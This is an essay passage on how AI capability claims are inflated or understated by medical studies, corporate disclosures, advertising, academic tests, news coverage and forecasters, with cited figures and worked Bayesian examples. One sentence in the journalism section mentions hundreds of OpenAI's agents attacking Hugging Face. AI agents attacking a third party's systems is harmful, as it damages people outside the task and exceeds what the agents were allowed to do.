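Academic authors have received much closer scrutiny than developers, particularly in medicine. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, searched for studies published from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning with expert clinicians at reading medical images. They found 81 non-randomised studies. In 61 of the abstracts, the authors wrote that AI did at least as well as the clinicians, including 23 in which they called it superior.

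The evidence was often weak. The typical study compared the software with only four experts. Nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the test before collecting the cases, and only six took place in a working clinic. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 to be at high risk of bias, which means that flaws in the design or analysis could have distorted the result. None of the 23 abstracts that called AI superior mentioned a need for prospective trials. Seven teams wrote that doctors could now use their algorithm, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in a real setting.

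These counts don't give a rate of inflated claims either. A study at high risk of bias may have reached the right answer, and some of the 61 favourable abstracts were surely fair. Only two randomised trials had published results by then, and only one favoured the AI. The other tested software for children's cataracts that had diagnosed 98% of cases correctly in an earlier, non-randomised study. In the trial, it diagnosed 87% correctly, compared with 99% for senior doctors. In the favourable trial, doctors who used a polyp detector during colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without it.

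*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the wording of 62 studies from 2019 that used machine learning to predict outcomes such as a cancer patient's survival. The reviewers looked for words such as "excellent", "perfect" and "novel", then read the context to decide whether the evidence justified them. In 35 of the studies (56%), at least one such word was unjustified.

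They also found a less visible form of spin. Of the 36 papers to which the question applied, 32 compared the authors' own models in the discussion section. None had listed this comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients were needed to detect a difference. One team planned to build models with five algorithms but reported two. An author who tries several models and writes about the best one has much the same advantage as a company that enters many versions on a leaderboard.

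Dhiman and colleagues point out that nobody has developed a formal method for detecting spin in this kind of study, so the 56% figure depends on their judgement of individual words. Both reviews are useful evidence about how researchers write, but they cover systems from before 2020 and so provide almost no evidence about what medical AI can do now.

### Medical tests of language models

Recent audits of medical research cover far more papers but rarely judge whether the authors claimed too much. *Frontier Lag* summarises three of them. Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 evaluations of language models in clinical medicine, of which 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomised trials. Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 papers from leading journals and found that 96.9% named the model version, but only about half gave the exact prompt, and 6.3% stated whether the model could search the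 web. Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026) mapped 11,628 records and found a growing delay between a model's release and the publication of studies that test it.

Details like these can raise or lower a score, so a reader who doesn't know them can't tell whether a result overstates or understates the model's capabilities.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that use AI also make claims about it, and these claims are easier to compare with what the companies do. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, studied 721 listed US companies from 2016 to mid-2024. To measure "AI talk", Li used ChatGPT to search managers' prepared remarks on quarterly investor calls for passages about AI work the company was currently doing itself. To measure "AI walk", Li calculated the share of jobs that involved AI from employees' CVs.

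Companies that talked more about AI did not go on to employ more AI staff, even two years later. Companies with more AI staff went on to file more AI patents, but talk did not predict patents. Li also found signs of a motive. Share prices tended to rise in the days around a call with more AI talk, though investors later lowered their valuations of companies that had not backed up the talk. Managers whose pay depended heavily on the share price were more likely to increase the talk without the hiring.

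This is good evidence that AI talk is a poor guide to AI investment, but it doesn't show what share of companies exaggerated. A company could spend heavily on data and computing without adding AI staff. Li also left out information and technology companies, so the results don't cover the businesses that develop AI.

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined official filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 index of large US companies between 2017 and 2025. A language model sorted 26,279 passages about AI, and Karasan used a hand-checked sample of 1,000 to correct its errors. A passage counted as operational only if the company explicitly reported already using AI for a stated purpose. The share of passages that counted as operational fell from 25.76% in 2017–2022 to 13.45% in 2023–2025.

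Reports of actual use also became 3.3 times as common, so the change doesn't necessarily show growing exaggeration. Other passages about AI increased faster. In the earlier period, a set of filings with 100 passages about AI had about 26 that described current use. The same number of filings in the later period had about 630 passages about AI, of which about 85 described current use. Most of the rest were general or unclear remarks. Some could be warnings that AI threatens the business, which would hardly count as hype. Karasan measured only what companies wrote and did not check whether they used AI as they reported.

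### Promotional videos

The highest percentage in any of these studies comes from advertising. *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) analysed 53 promotional videos for generative AI products aimed at designers and other creative workers, and classified 50 of the videos (94%) as mystifying AI.

Their category is very broad. A video could qualify by exaggerating what the product does, calling a feature "magic", showing a result without the prompt that produced it, or leaving out the product's risks. Many short advertisements for any kind of product would qualify too. The researchers chose the videos partly by number of views and did not test whether the products worked as advertised. Most of the videos also included useful information, and 17 explained something about how the product worked.

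Some of their examples come closer to inflated claims. In one video, the company promised "the best Windows ever" in large type and disclosed in tiny, pale type that it had simulated the screens. But the 94% mainly describes the style of AI advertising. A count of videos like that one would be a better measure of exaggeration and would almost certainly be lower.

### The case against underclaiming

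People can also understate AI capabilities. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman argued that his colleagues often described language systems as weaker than they were, partly to counter hype. One of his examples was Jia and Liang's 2017 finding that a distracting sentence could fool reading systems. Researchers kept citing it as if it described current technology after newer systems had become much harder to fool.

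Bowman saw two dangers in underclaiming. People who can see that a system works will stop trusting experts who tell them it doesn't, and may then ignore those experts' warnings about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. Society will also be less prepared for the effects of much more capable systems.

Overstating AI capabilities can do more immediate damage than understating them when the decision is about purchasing. A hospital that believes an inflated claim may buy a tool that misses sick patients, while a hospital that believes an understated one only misses out on a useful product. This doesn't hold for security. A government that believes AI can't find serious software flaws has no reason to speed up its repairs, and attackers may already know that it can.

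Bowman supported his argument with examples, so he could not show how common the problem was.

### How far behind are academic tests?

For their audit *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched a large catalogue of research published from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that reported tests of a named language model in a field such as medicine, law, education or programming. They compared the most capable model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

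The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap to the best model was 10.45 points. That is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

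The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave the test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication.

| How the test was dated | Median gap in points | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed on the day of publication | 14.84 | 14 months of progress |
| Assumed 180 days earlier (main estimate) | 10.45 | 10 months |
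| Assumed 365 days earlier | 3.83 | 4 months |
| Only the 746 scored papers with a stated date | 3.52 | 3 months |

(The assumed dates apply only to papers that gave none.)

The bottom row involves no guessing, but authors who record the date may also be more careful to test a recent model, so 3.52 could be too low for the other papers. Many authors also wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit usually treated as the old GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead chose the likely version from the date, the median fell to 9.01. By every estimate, the typical paper was behind, but the gap could be from a few months to more than a year.

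Drawing a conclusion about "AI" in general from tests of an older model is a problem, even though testing an older model is reasonable. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contained such a general conclusion, and the odds of one rose by about 23% a year. Readers often can't tell from the abstract how the model was set up. Of 1,044 papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 2.2% mentioned in the abstract whether the researchers had switched this ability on.

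The 52.5% figure includes favourable conclusions, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring", as well as unfavourable ones, so it is not the share of papers that understate AI. Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative findings to use older models than papers with positive ones, which would have suggested that outdated tests were causing the pessimism. They found no significant difference in the age of the models.

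The audit also did not repeat any of the tests with better models. Some of the failures would probably disappear and others would remain, but the audit can't show how many. Its best-supported finding is that the research literature describes AI as it was some time ago, often without making that clear.

A stricter count found far fewer problem papers. In fields where readers would expect a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers used a model at least 12 points behind, relied on a test that was too basic or left out important settings, and had an abstract that generalised about AI without any human comparison. This is probably a better estimate of how many papers would seriously mislead a reader about current AI, though it too includes papers with both favourable and unfavourable conclusions.

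### When "AI can't" expires

Even a careful negative result can go out of date before most readers see it. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects, so "AI can't do freelancers' work" was then a fair summary.

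In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, but it is no longer reasonable to claim that AI can't do this kind of work. The original result is still correct for the agents Mazeika and colleagues tested.

Thirteen months is a short time in academic publishing. If a researcher ran a similar test in October 2025 and published it in April 2026, other authors could easily still be citing it in 2027. The choice of model matters too. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is about 21% in Anthropic's table, so a researcher who tested only that model in November 2026 would have found half the best model's rate.

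Evaluators could state what would make their findings obsolete. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 20 reports on AI evaluations from 2023 to 2025 and found none that did. The statement could be as short as "this no longer applies once any agent completes 10% of the projects". It would also help to include the model and the month in the main claim, because people are more likely to quote that than the methods section.

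### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

The claim that 95% of companies' AI projects fail is probably the most widely repeated negative statistic about AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Zhu and colleagues repeat the figure without qualification in their paper on hype.

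The report's own numbers don't support the popular version. For AI tools built for a specific business task, it gave roughly these figures:

| Stage | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Investigated such a tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put one into successful use | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried one of these tools. Among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded (5% divided by 20%), so the failure rate was about 75%. General tools such as ChatGPT did better, and about 40% of organisations put them into use.

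The evidence was also limited to 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of public announcements, none of which used a random sample of companies. The researchers looked for a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. A project could save staff time and still miss that standard, especially if the company didn't measure the time saved. The research group also had a stake in the diagnosis, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents and recommended agents as part of the solution.

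Many company pilots probably had not paid off by mid-2025, but that would be weak evidence about what AI can do. A capable system will fail if it can't reach the company's data or if nobody changes how the work is organised. The statistic is best read as a rough finding about how companies were adopting AI in 2025.

### Who errs in which direction?

Direct evidence supports only some of the incentives in the table below. Li linked AI talk to share prices and managers' pay. The others are plausible inferences, and *Frontier Lag* explicitly leaves open why researchers test older models.

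| Speaker | Likely direction of error | What researchers measured | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Over, but sometimes under for dangerous abilities | No rate of inflation; 63.2% of highlighted benchmarks appeared in one developer's announcements (Baack and colleagues) | Winning customers and investors; reassuring regulators |
| Medical researchers, 2010–2019 | Over | 58 of 81 studies at high risk of bias (Nagendran and colleagues); overly strong words in 35 of 62 (Dhiman and colleagues) | Publication and attention |
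| Academics who test language models | Both, with a lag that favours understatement | Median gap of 10.45 points; 52.5% of abstracts generalise to "AI" (*Frontier Lag*) | Cheaper, easier access to older models; broader conclusions attract readers |
| Listed companies that use AI | Over | AI talk did not predict later AI hiring (Li); 13.45% of recent AI passages described current use (Karasan) | Share price and managers' pay |
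| Advertisers of AI products | Over | 50 of 53 videos mystified AI (Zhu and colleagues) | Sales |
| Critics of AI hype | Under | No rate; Bowman gave examples | Correcting hype; attention; sometimes selling a remedy |

Developers have the most mixed incentives, because low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring. A study that looked only at launch posts would miss any understatement of those abilities.

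Averaging the percentages in the table would be meaningless because the studies counted different things. Overly strong words such as "excellent" appeared in 56% of the cancer papers, 94% of the videos mystified AI, for example by calling a feature "magic", and 52.5% of the abstracts generalised. The mean is about 68%, but this is not the share of inflated claims in any set. Some of the errors also point in opposite directions and would cancel out.

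Better data would solve only part of this, because the overall rate also depends on how the claims are weighted. Suppose researchers used the same scale for everyone and found that 10 of 100 launch posts and 450 of 900 academic papers were inflated. The average of the two rates would be 30%, but 46% of all the claims would be inflated, which is the right figure for someone checking the quality of published claims. If each launch post had a hundred times as many readers as each paper, only about 13% of the claims people read would be inflated, and that would be the right figure for someone asking what the public hears.

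## What does news coverage add to AI announcements, and what does it leave out?

Most people hear about AI milestones from the news, not from the developer's post. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it described "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". In the Ars Technica headline that Chan quotes, this became "near-human" abilities, with no mention of comprehension or fluency. The headline included the word "claimed", which attributed the description to someone else but didn't indicate whether it was right.

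Studies of AI news have mostly counted its topics, sources and tone. The Cardiff team's work on health news instead matched each article with the announcement it reported. The AI studies show how heavily reporters rely on developers, but not how often reporters make a stronger claim than the developer did.

### Who gets quoted

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as academia. He also cites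 a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story.

A newer count, in Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found an even larger share for industry. In New York Times articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Reporters called industry insiders "AI experts" but, in one article, called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and three months of one newspaper can't show a trend across the press.

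The tone of an article varies with the sources it quotes. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Coders recorded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the product. Academics building the product counted as having a stake.

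| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's subject may explain both whom it quotes and how critical it is, since reporters call the company about a product launch and call critics about biased software. Quoting outsiders may therefore not be what makes an article critical. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

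Vicsek and colleagues found little of the language usually associated with hype, such as comparisons with electricity or fire. Where it appeared, it was often limited to one or two sentences linked to someone from the industry. Articles about how AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. But their sample runs from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT, when newspapers were publishing much less about AI.

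### News follows launches

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Parliament, counted 293,729 articles on the subject in mainstream media worldwide from January 2022 to July 2025. Fewer than 1,000 appeared each month in 2022, but the monthly count had risen twelvefold by June 2023. Coverage peaked when companies released models or built them into products, and when governments moved to regulate them.

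The timing of news coverage favours the developer's account, because reporters write most about a model when it is new, and the developer may then have the only results. Epoch AI, for example, published its lower score for o3 four months after OpenAI previewed the model.

Coverage also concentrated on ChatGPT. For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets from 2022 to 2024 and found 1,631 that centred on language models. According to a summary of the paper, ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of those and Anthropic's Claude in 2.5%. A reader who followed AI through the news in those years would have learned little about how rival systems compared.

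It is harder to say whether the coverage is too positive or too negative. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues' software classified fewer than 30% of mainstream articles as negative. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to analyse 8,924 articles about AI from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33.1% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But their estimate for North American articles on other subjects was 40.8%, so the AI coverage was slightly less negative than other news there. The North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to teach a lesson about caution, but the difference fell to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally gloomier tone of North American coverage.

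An article's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. A negative article would exaggerate what AI can do if it warned that AI can already empty any bank account, while a cheerful article about a tool for sorting email might understate what current systems can do.

### Where the limits go

Vicsek and colleagues found that 53% of the articles they studied mentioned shortcomings in what AI could do. But a mention doesn't help much if few readers reach it. In 2019, for example, CNN reported that AI might be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. Near the end of the article, an expert said the real story was the "shoddy" standard of the tests.

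That example comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*. The two Princeton computer scientists had noticed that many articles misled readers in similar ways. They analysed more than 50 stories from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and compiled 18 recurring problems, which they sorted into four groups:

- flawed comparisons between AI and people;
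- exaggerated, incorrect or untestable claims;
- uncritical use of sources who have an interest in the product;
- limits that the article omits or plays down.

The blog post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* identifies 19 problems in one New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product for marking homework. The reporter wrote that the software "teaches itself how to score", but it only compared students' answers with correct ones that people had entered.

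Five of the pitfalls matter most for milestone claims, because each can inflate one of the dimensions that raters would score.

| Pitfall | Example from the checklist | What it can inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human skills | Software that did one narrow part of a diagnosis "may be able to diagnose disease" as well as doctors | Comparison and scope |
| Incorrect claims about what a study reports | A study cited as evidence for machine learning never mentioned it | Any dimension |
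| Reuse of the company's terms | "Read students' handwriting", a phrase from Bakpax's website | Any dimension |
| Playing down human work | Online courses "freed teachers from lecturing", though people have to record and maintain them | Autonomy |
| Numbers without caveats | A crime-prediction program had "90% accuracy", with no explanation of what that meant | Scope |

Kapoor and Narayanan did not count how often each pitfall occurred in their sample, so their list shows only what can go wrong. It also covers few of the ways reporters can understate AI. Some entries have become dated. The first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting independently of people, which was usually a mistake in 2022. But a journalist who avoided such descriptions in 2026 could not have reported how hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

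The opposite instruction, to deny agency whenever AI comes up, would be just as unhelpful. According to the summary of Nguyen and Wischnewski's paper, only about 6% of sentences whose subject was a language model explicitly denied that it could act or think. But they also found that reporters used human-sounding language for several purposes. Some repeated the companies' descriptions, while others called chatbots "bullshitters".

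### What a reporter can check by the deadline

Some of these failures come from the conditions reporters work under. Under an embargo, a company gives reporters material early if they agree not to publish before a set time. The extra hours help, but reporters may not be free to show the material to outside experts, and they know their competitors will publish at the same moment. A press call can give them even less opportunity to check a claim, as when OpenAI used one to announce its Navier-Stokes result before outsiders had seen the proof.

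Sceptical coverage can be just as rushed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "major upgrade" at a press briefing. Krietzberg (2025) wrote the same day, in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, that the model seemed more incremental than groundbreaking, and quoted a researcher who found it disappointing "relative to what people were expecting". That may have been a fair comment on OpenAI's promotion, but a model can disappoint people who expected a revolution and still be much better than the one it replaces. Establishing how much better takes longer than a day.

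If the model is unreleased, reporters can't try it, and outside experts often can't either. Reporters also tend to call the same few experts. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* looked at news mentions of the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the US and found that a very small number got most of the attention. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher, has argued that reporters who repeat whatever a model's producer tells them "end up becoming a PR machine" (Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*). Brennen also pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which leave newsrooms with fewer people who would spot the problem.

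Reporters could check a claim after publication, when the deadline has passed, but that would leave them less time to cover the next launch. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center told a conference in March 2026 that reporters often cover a claim and don't go back to see whether it came true, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

A correction can arrive within days, as it did for Weil's post about the Erdős problems, or after more than two years, as it did for A-Lab. It also has to reach the people who read the original. Suppose a million people read an inflated story and 100,000 read the correction, including 40,000 who had read the story. The correction's audience is 10% as large as the story's, but only 4% of the story's readers saw the correction. Comparing page views would therefore make corrections look more effective than they are. The AI cases don't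 show what share of the original readers saw the correction.

### When correction becomes a genre

In December 2025, MIT Technology Review tried to correct a year of AI coverage with a package called *Hype Correction*. It included an examination of Altman's public statements, an explainer on whether AI was a financial bubble, a long report on whether coding tools made programmers more productive, and an article on why a model that could pass the bar exam had not replaced lawyers. Checking old claims against what happened is a better use of reporters' time than rewriting launch posts. In January 2025, for example, Altman had written that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced, and by December reporters could compare this with results.

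Will Douglas Heaven's opening essay was careful in places. He warned that the reaction against hype could go too far and that a disappointing product does not mean progress has stopped. He also questioned the claim that 95% of companies got no value from AI, but overlooked that the figure includes organisations that never ran a pilot.

Heaven's judgement about the pace of progress has not held up well. He wrote that updates to the technology were "no longer the step changes they once were", citing GPT-5 as his main example. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra far outscored its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness. Heaven couldn't have known that would happen, but one launch was weak evidence for a trend. He also called it "obvious" that language models would not lead to AGI, but that is a forecast, and AGI has no agreed definition.

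Corrections of AI hype can lose their caveats when others summarize them, just as announcements do. *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025* (JL, 2025), a blog post that reprints Heaven's essay, opens with a digest of the essay's most negative sentences. The digest keeps the remark that AI cannot replace humans but omits the warning about going too far and the praise for recent models. Anyone who read only the digest would come away with a more pessimistic view than Heaven's.

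An outlet that becomes known for debunking AI hype also has a reason to keep finding it. Reporters can guard against this by treating a correction like any other claim about AI. They can date it, name the model and state what test result would show that the correction is out of date.

### Three headlines from one announcement

Suppose an invented company, Halden Labs, announces that its new model, Tern, "outperforms professional engineers" at fixing software. Tern fixed 148 of 200 real bugs and the engineers fixed 121. A reporter might write any of these headlines:

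- **Inflated:** "AI is now better than engineers at fixing software"
- **Accurate:** "Unreleased AI matches contractors at fixing bugs in its maker's own test"
- **Understated:** "AI still can't fix software without human help"

To choose between them, the reporter needs five facts that may not be in the announcement.

| Question | Answer in this case | Effect on the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | Halden, which also chose the bugs | "In its maker's own test" |
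| Against whom? | Contractors who had never seen the code and had an hour for each bug | "Contractors", not "engineers" |
| On what version? | An internal one with more computing power than customers will get | "Unreleased" |
| With how much human help? | Staff gave hints on 30 bugs that Tern had failed to fix, and it then fixed 20 of them | "Matches", not "better than" |
| What can outsiders check? | Halden published every fix, but nobody outside can run the model | The reporter can have the count of 148 confirmed, but not the account of the hints |

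The hints make the biggest difference. Without them, Tern fixed 128 bugs, 7 more than the contractors, and a lead that small could easily be luck. Its lead of 27 with the hints is probably too large to be luck. The understated headline is also wrong, because Tern fixed 64% of the bugs without help.

Different answers would justify a stronger headline. If an outside group had tested the released version, without hints, against the people who maintain the software, and Tern had still won by 27, a reporter could fairly write that AI had beaten engineers at fixing bugs in their own code. Avoiding that headline out of general caution would understate the result. If Halden refused to answer, the reporter could still publish, but should mention the refusal near the top of the story.

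### Do the lessons from health apply?

The finding most likely to apply to AI news is that reporters repeat the wording of press releases. AI reporters also write to deadlines using company material, and they often have less to check it against. For example, The Next Web repeated OpenAI's scores for Astra but left out the footnote about the harness.

The largest developers would probably get just as much coverage if they worded their announcements carefully. Trainee journalists in the health research chose stories mainly for their topic and likely audience, and a new OpenAI model will make the news however the company describes it. A little-known laboratory may depend more on a bold claim to get coverage, but the health studies can't show whether it does, because most of their press releases came from prominent universities and journals.

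It is also uncertain whether AI companies would accept the changes. Even the press offices that volunteered for the health trial turned down many of the suggestions, and a company trying to raise money has more to lose from a modest headline than those offices did. More careful news stories wouldn't reach people who get the claim directly from the developer, such as those who watched Google's edited Gemini video.

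A developer could measure whether reporters mention test conditions more often when a press release states them prominently. Over a series of launches, it would randomly send some reporters a release with the conditions in the first sentence and others a release with the same conditions in a footnote. If half of the stories based on the footnote version mentioned the conditions, detecting a rise to 60% with the first-sentence version would take about 390 stories in each group, and more if reporters copied from one another.

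## Do AI announcements mislead forecasters?

Forecasters read the same launch posts as reporters but have to turn them into probabilities, such as a 30% chance that AI will replace most programmers by 2030. An inflated announcement can push a forecast too high, but a forecaster who distrusts every announcement can miss a real advance. Some early AI researchers expected far too much progress, while forecasting panels since 2022 have mostly expected too little.

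### How far should a claim move a forecast?

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system can do a certain task. Labs announce 90% of the capabilities they really have, and they would also announce 30% of those they don't have, through error or exaggeration. In 1,000 such cases, 200 capabilities are real and labs announce 180 of them. The other 800 are not real, but labs announce 240 of those too. So 180 of the 420 announcements are true, and an announcement should raise the forecaster's belief from 20% to 43%:

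P(real | announced) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

If the claim comes with a computer-checked proof, the 30% might fall to 1% rather than zero, because the formal statement may not match the announced theorem. Labs would then make 8 false announcements, and belief in the claim should rise to 96% (180 of 188).

The result depends heavily on how often labs announce capabilities they don't have, and nobody has measured that rate. The announcement would raise belief to 69% if the rate were 10% instead of 30%, but only to 27% if it were 60%.

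Forecasters also have to decide which claim to update on. GPT-5's search for solutions to Erdős problems was strong evidence that it could find forgotten papers and much weaker evidence that it could solve open problems.

### Ten reports of one press release

The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. An announcement is three times as likely if the capability is real (90%) as if it isn't (30%), so the forecaster multiplies the odds by 3 and gets 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

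Suppose the forecaster then reads ten news stories about the announcement. Counting each story as new evidence would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, raising the probability above 99.99%. But if all ten reporters worked from the same press release, they would have written much the same stories whether or not the capability was real. Once the forecaster has read the press release, the stories add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 43%.

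If an outside test would confirm 95% of real capabilities and only 10% of unreal ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a capability is real by 9.5, which raises a forecaster's belief from 43% to 88%. But the tester has to be able to catch the developer's mistakes. Rerunning Sakana AI's code with the same faulty scorer would have produced the same false speed-ups.

Some forecasters may prefer to mark every claim down by the same amount. If 43% of bare announcements and 96% of announcements with computer-checked proofs are true, and there are equal numbers of each, about 69% are true overall. A forecaster who gave every claim a 69% chance would be right on average, but would overrate each bare announcement and underrate each one with a proof by about 26 points.

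### What counts as a gold medal?

A forecasting question needs a rule for deciding what happened. The rule might rely on a company's statement, an independent test or an official body's ruling. In July 2025, these led to different answers to what sounded like the same question about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each.

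On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Three former medallists had graded its proofs for the company. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, and the Olympiad's own graders had marked its proofs. The Olympiad's president confirmed DeepMind's score but said the organisers could not validate AI companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

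Neither model was available to the public. MathArena, an independent testing project, gave the same problems to publicly available models. The best of them scored 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze.

| How the question resolves | Answer at the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A company states that its model reached the gold score | Yes, from 19 July |
| The Olympiad's graders confirm the score | Yes, from 21 July |
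| An outside tester gets the gold score from a publicly available model | No |
| The Olympiad certifies that nobody helped the model | No |
| A model solves all six problems | No |

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, counts Olympiad gold as a correct prediction because of DeepMind's score. A question that closed on 20 July would have resolved "yes" if it accepted a company's statement, but "no" if it required an official ruling.

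The wording should affect the forecast too. In the earlier example, labs made 420 announcements in 1,000 cases, but only 200 of the capabilities were real. A good forecaster would therefore give a 42% chance that a lab announces the capability and a 20% chance that the capability exists. Quoting the 42% as the chance that AI can do the task would more than double the forecaster's estimate.

### Expecting too much

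In the mid-1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped create the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of a book on mathematical logic. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new theorem. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) notes that the best chess programs were still well below master level in 1968. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline.

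The Logic Theorist's proofs were real, but Simon and Newell wrongly took its success on known theorems in elementary logic as a sign that much harder problems would soon be solved.

The archive collects only failed and still-open predictions, so it can't show how often early researchers were wrong. It also includes a 1970 prediction, which a magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

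In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a broader sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to newer ones. If forecasters had been responding closely to results, their estimates should have differed more from one decade to the next. But the study did not examine what prompted each prediction, so it doesn't show that announcements caused the optimism.

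Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. It also found that people often exaggerate how extreme that period's best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the earlier predictions had failed. A second wave of hype followed in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow commercial tasks.

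### Expecting too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute checked the forecasts in 2025. Here are the average probabilities each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
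|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad multiple-choice test) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four failures are correlated, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all of them. Still, Olympiad gold happened after the superforecasters had given it about a 1 in 43 chance.

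The institute later started a regular panel, LEAP. In October 2026, Todd scored several of its forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

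The largest miss Todd describes comes from a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof in September 2026, roughly 28 years earlier.

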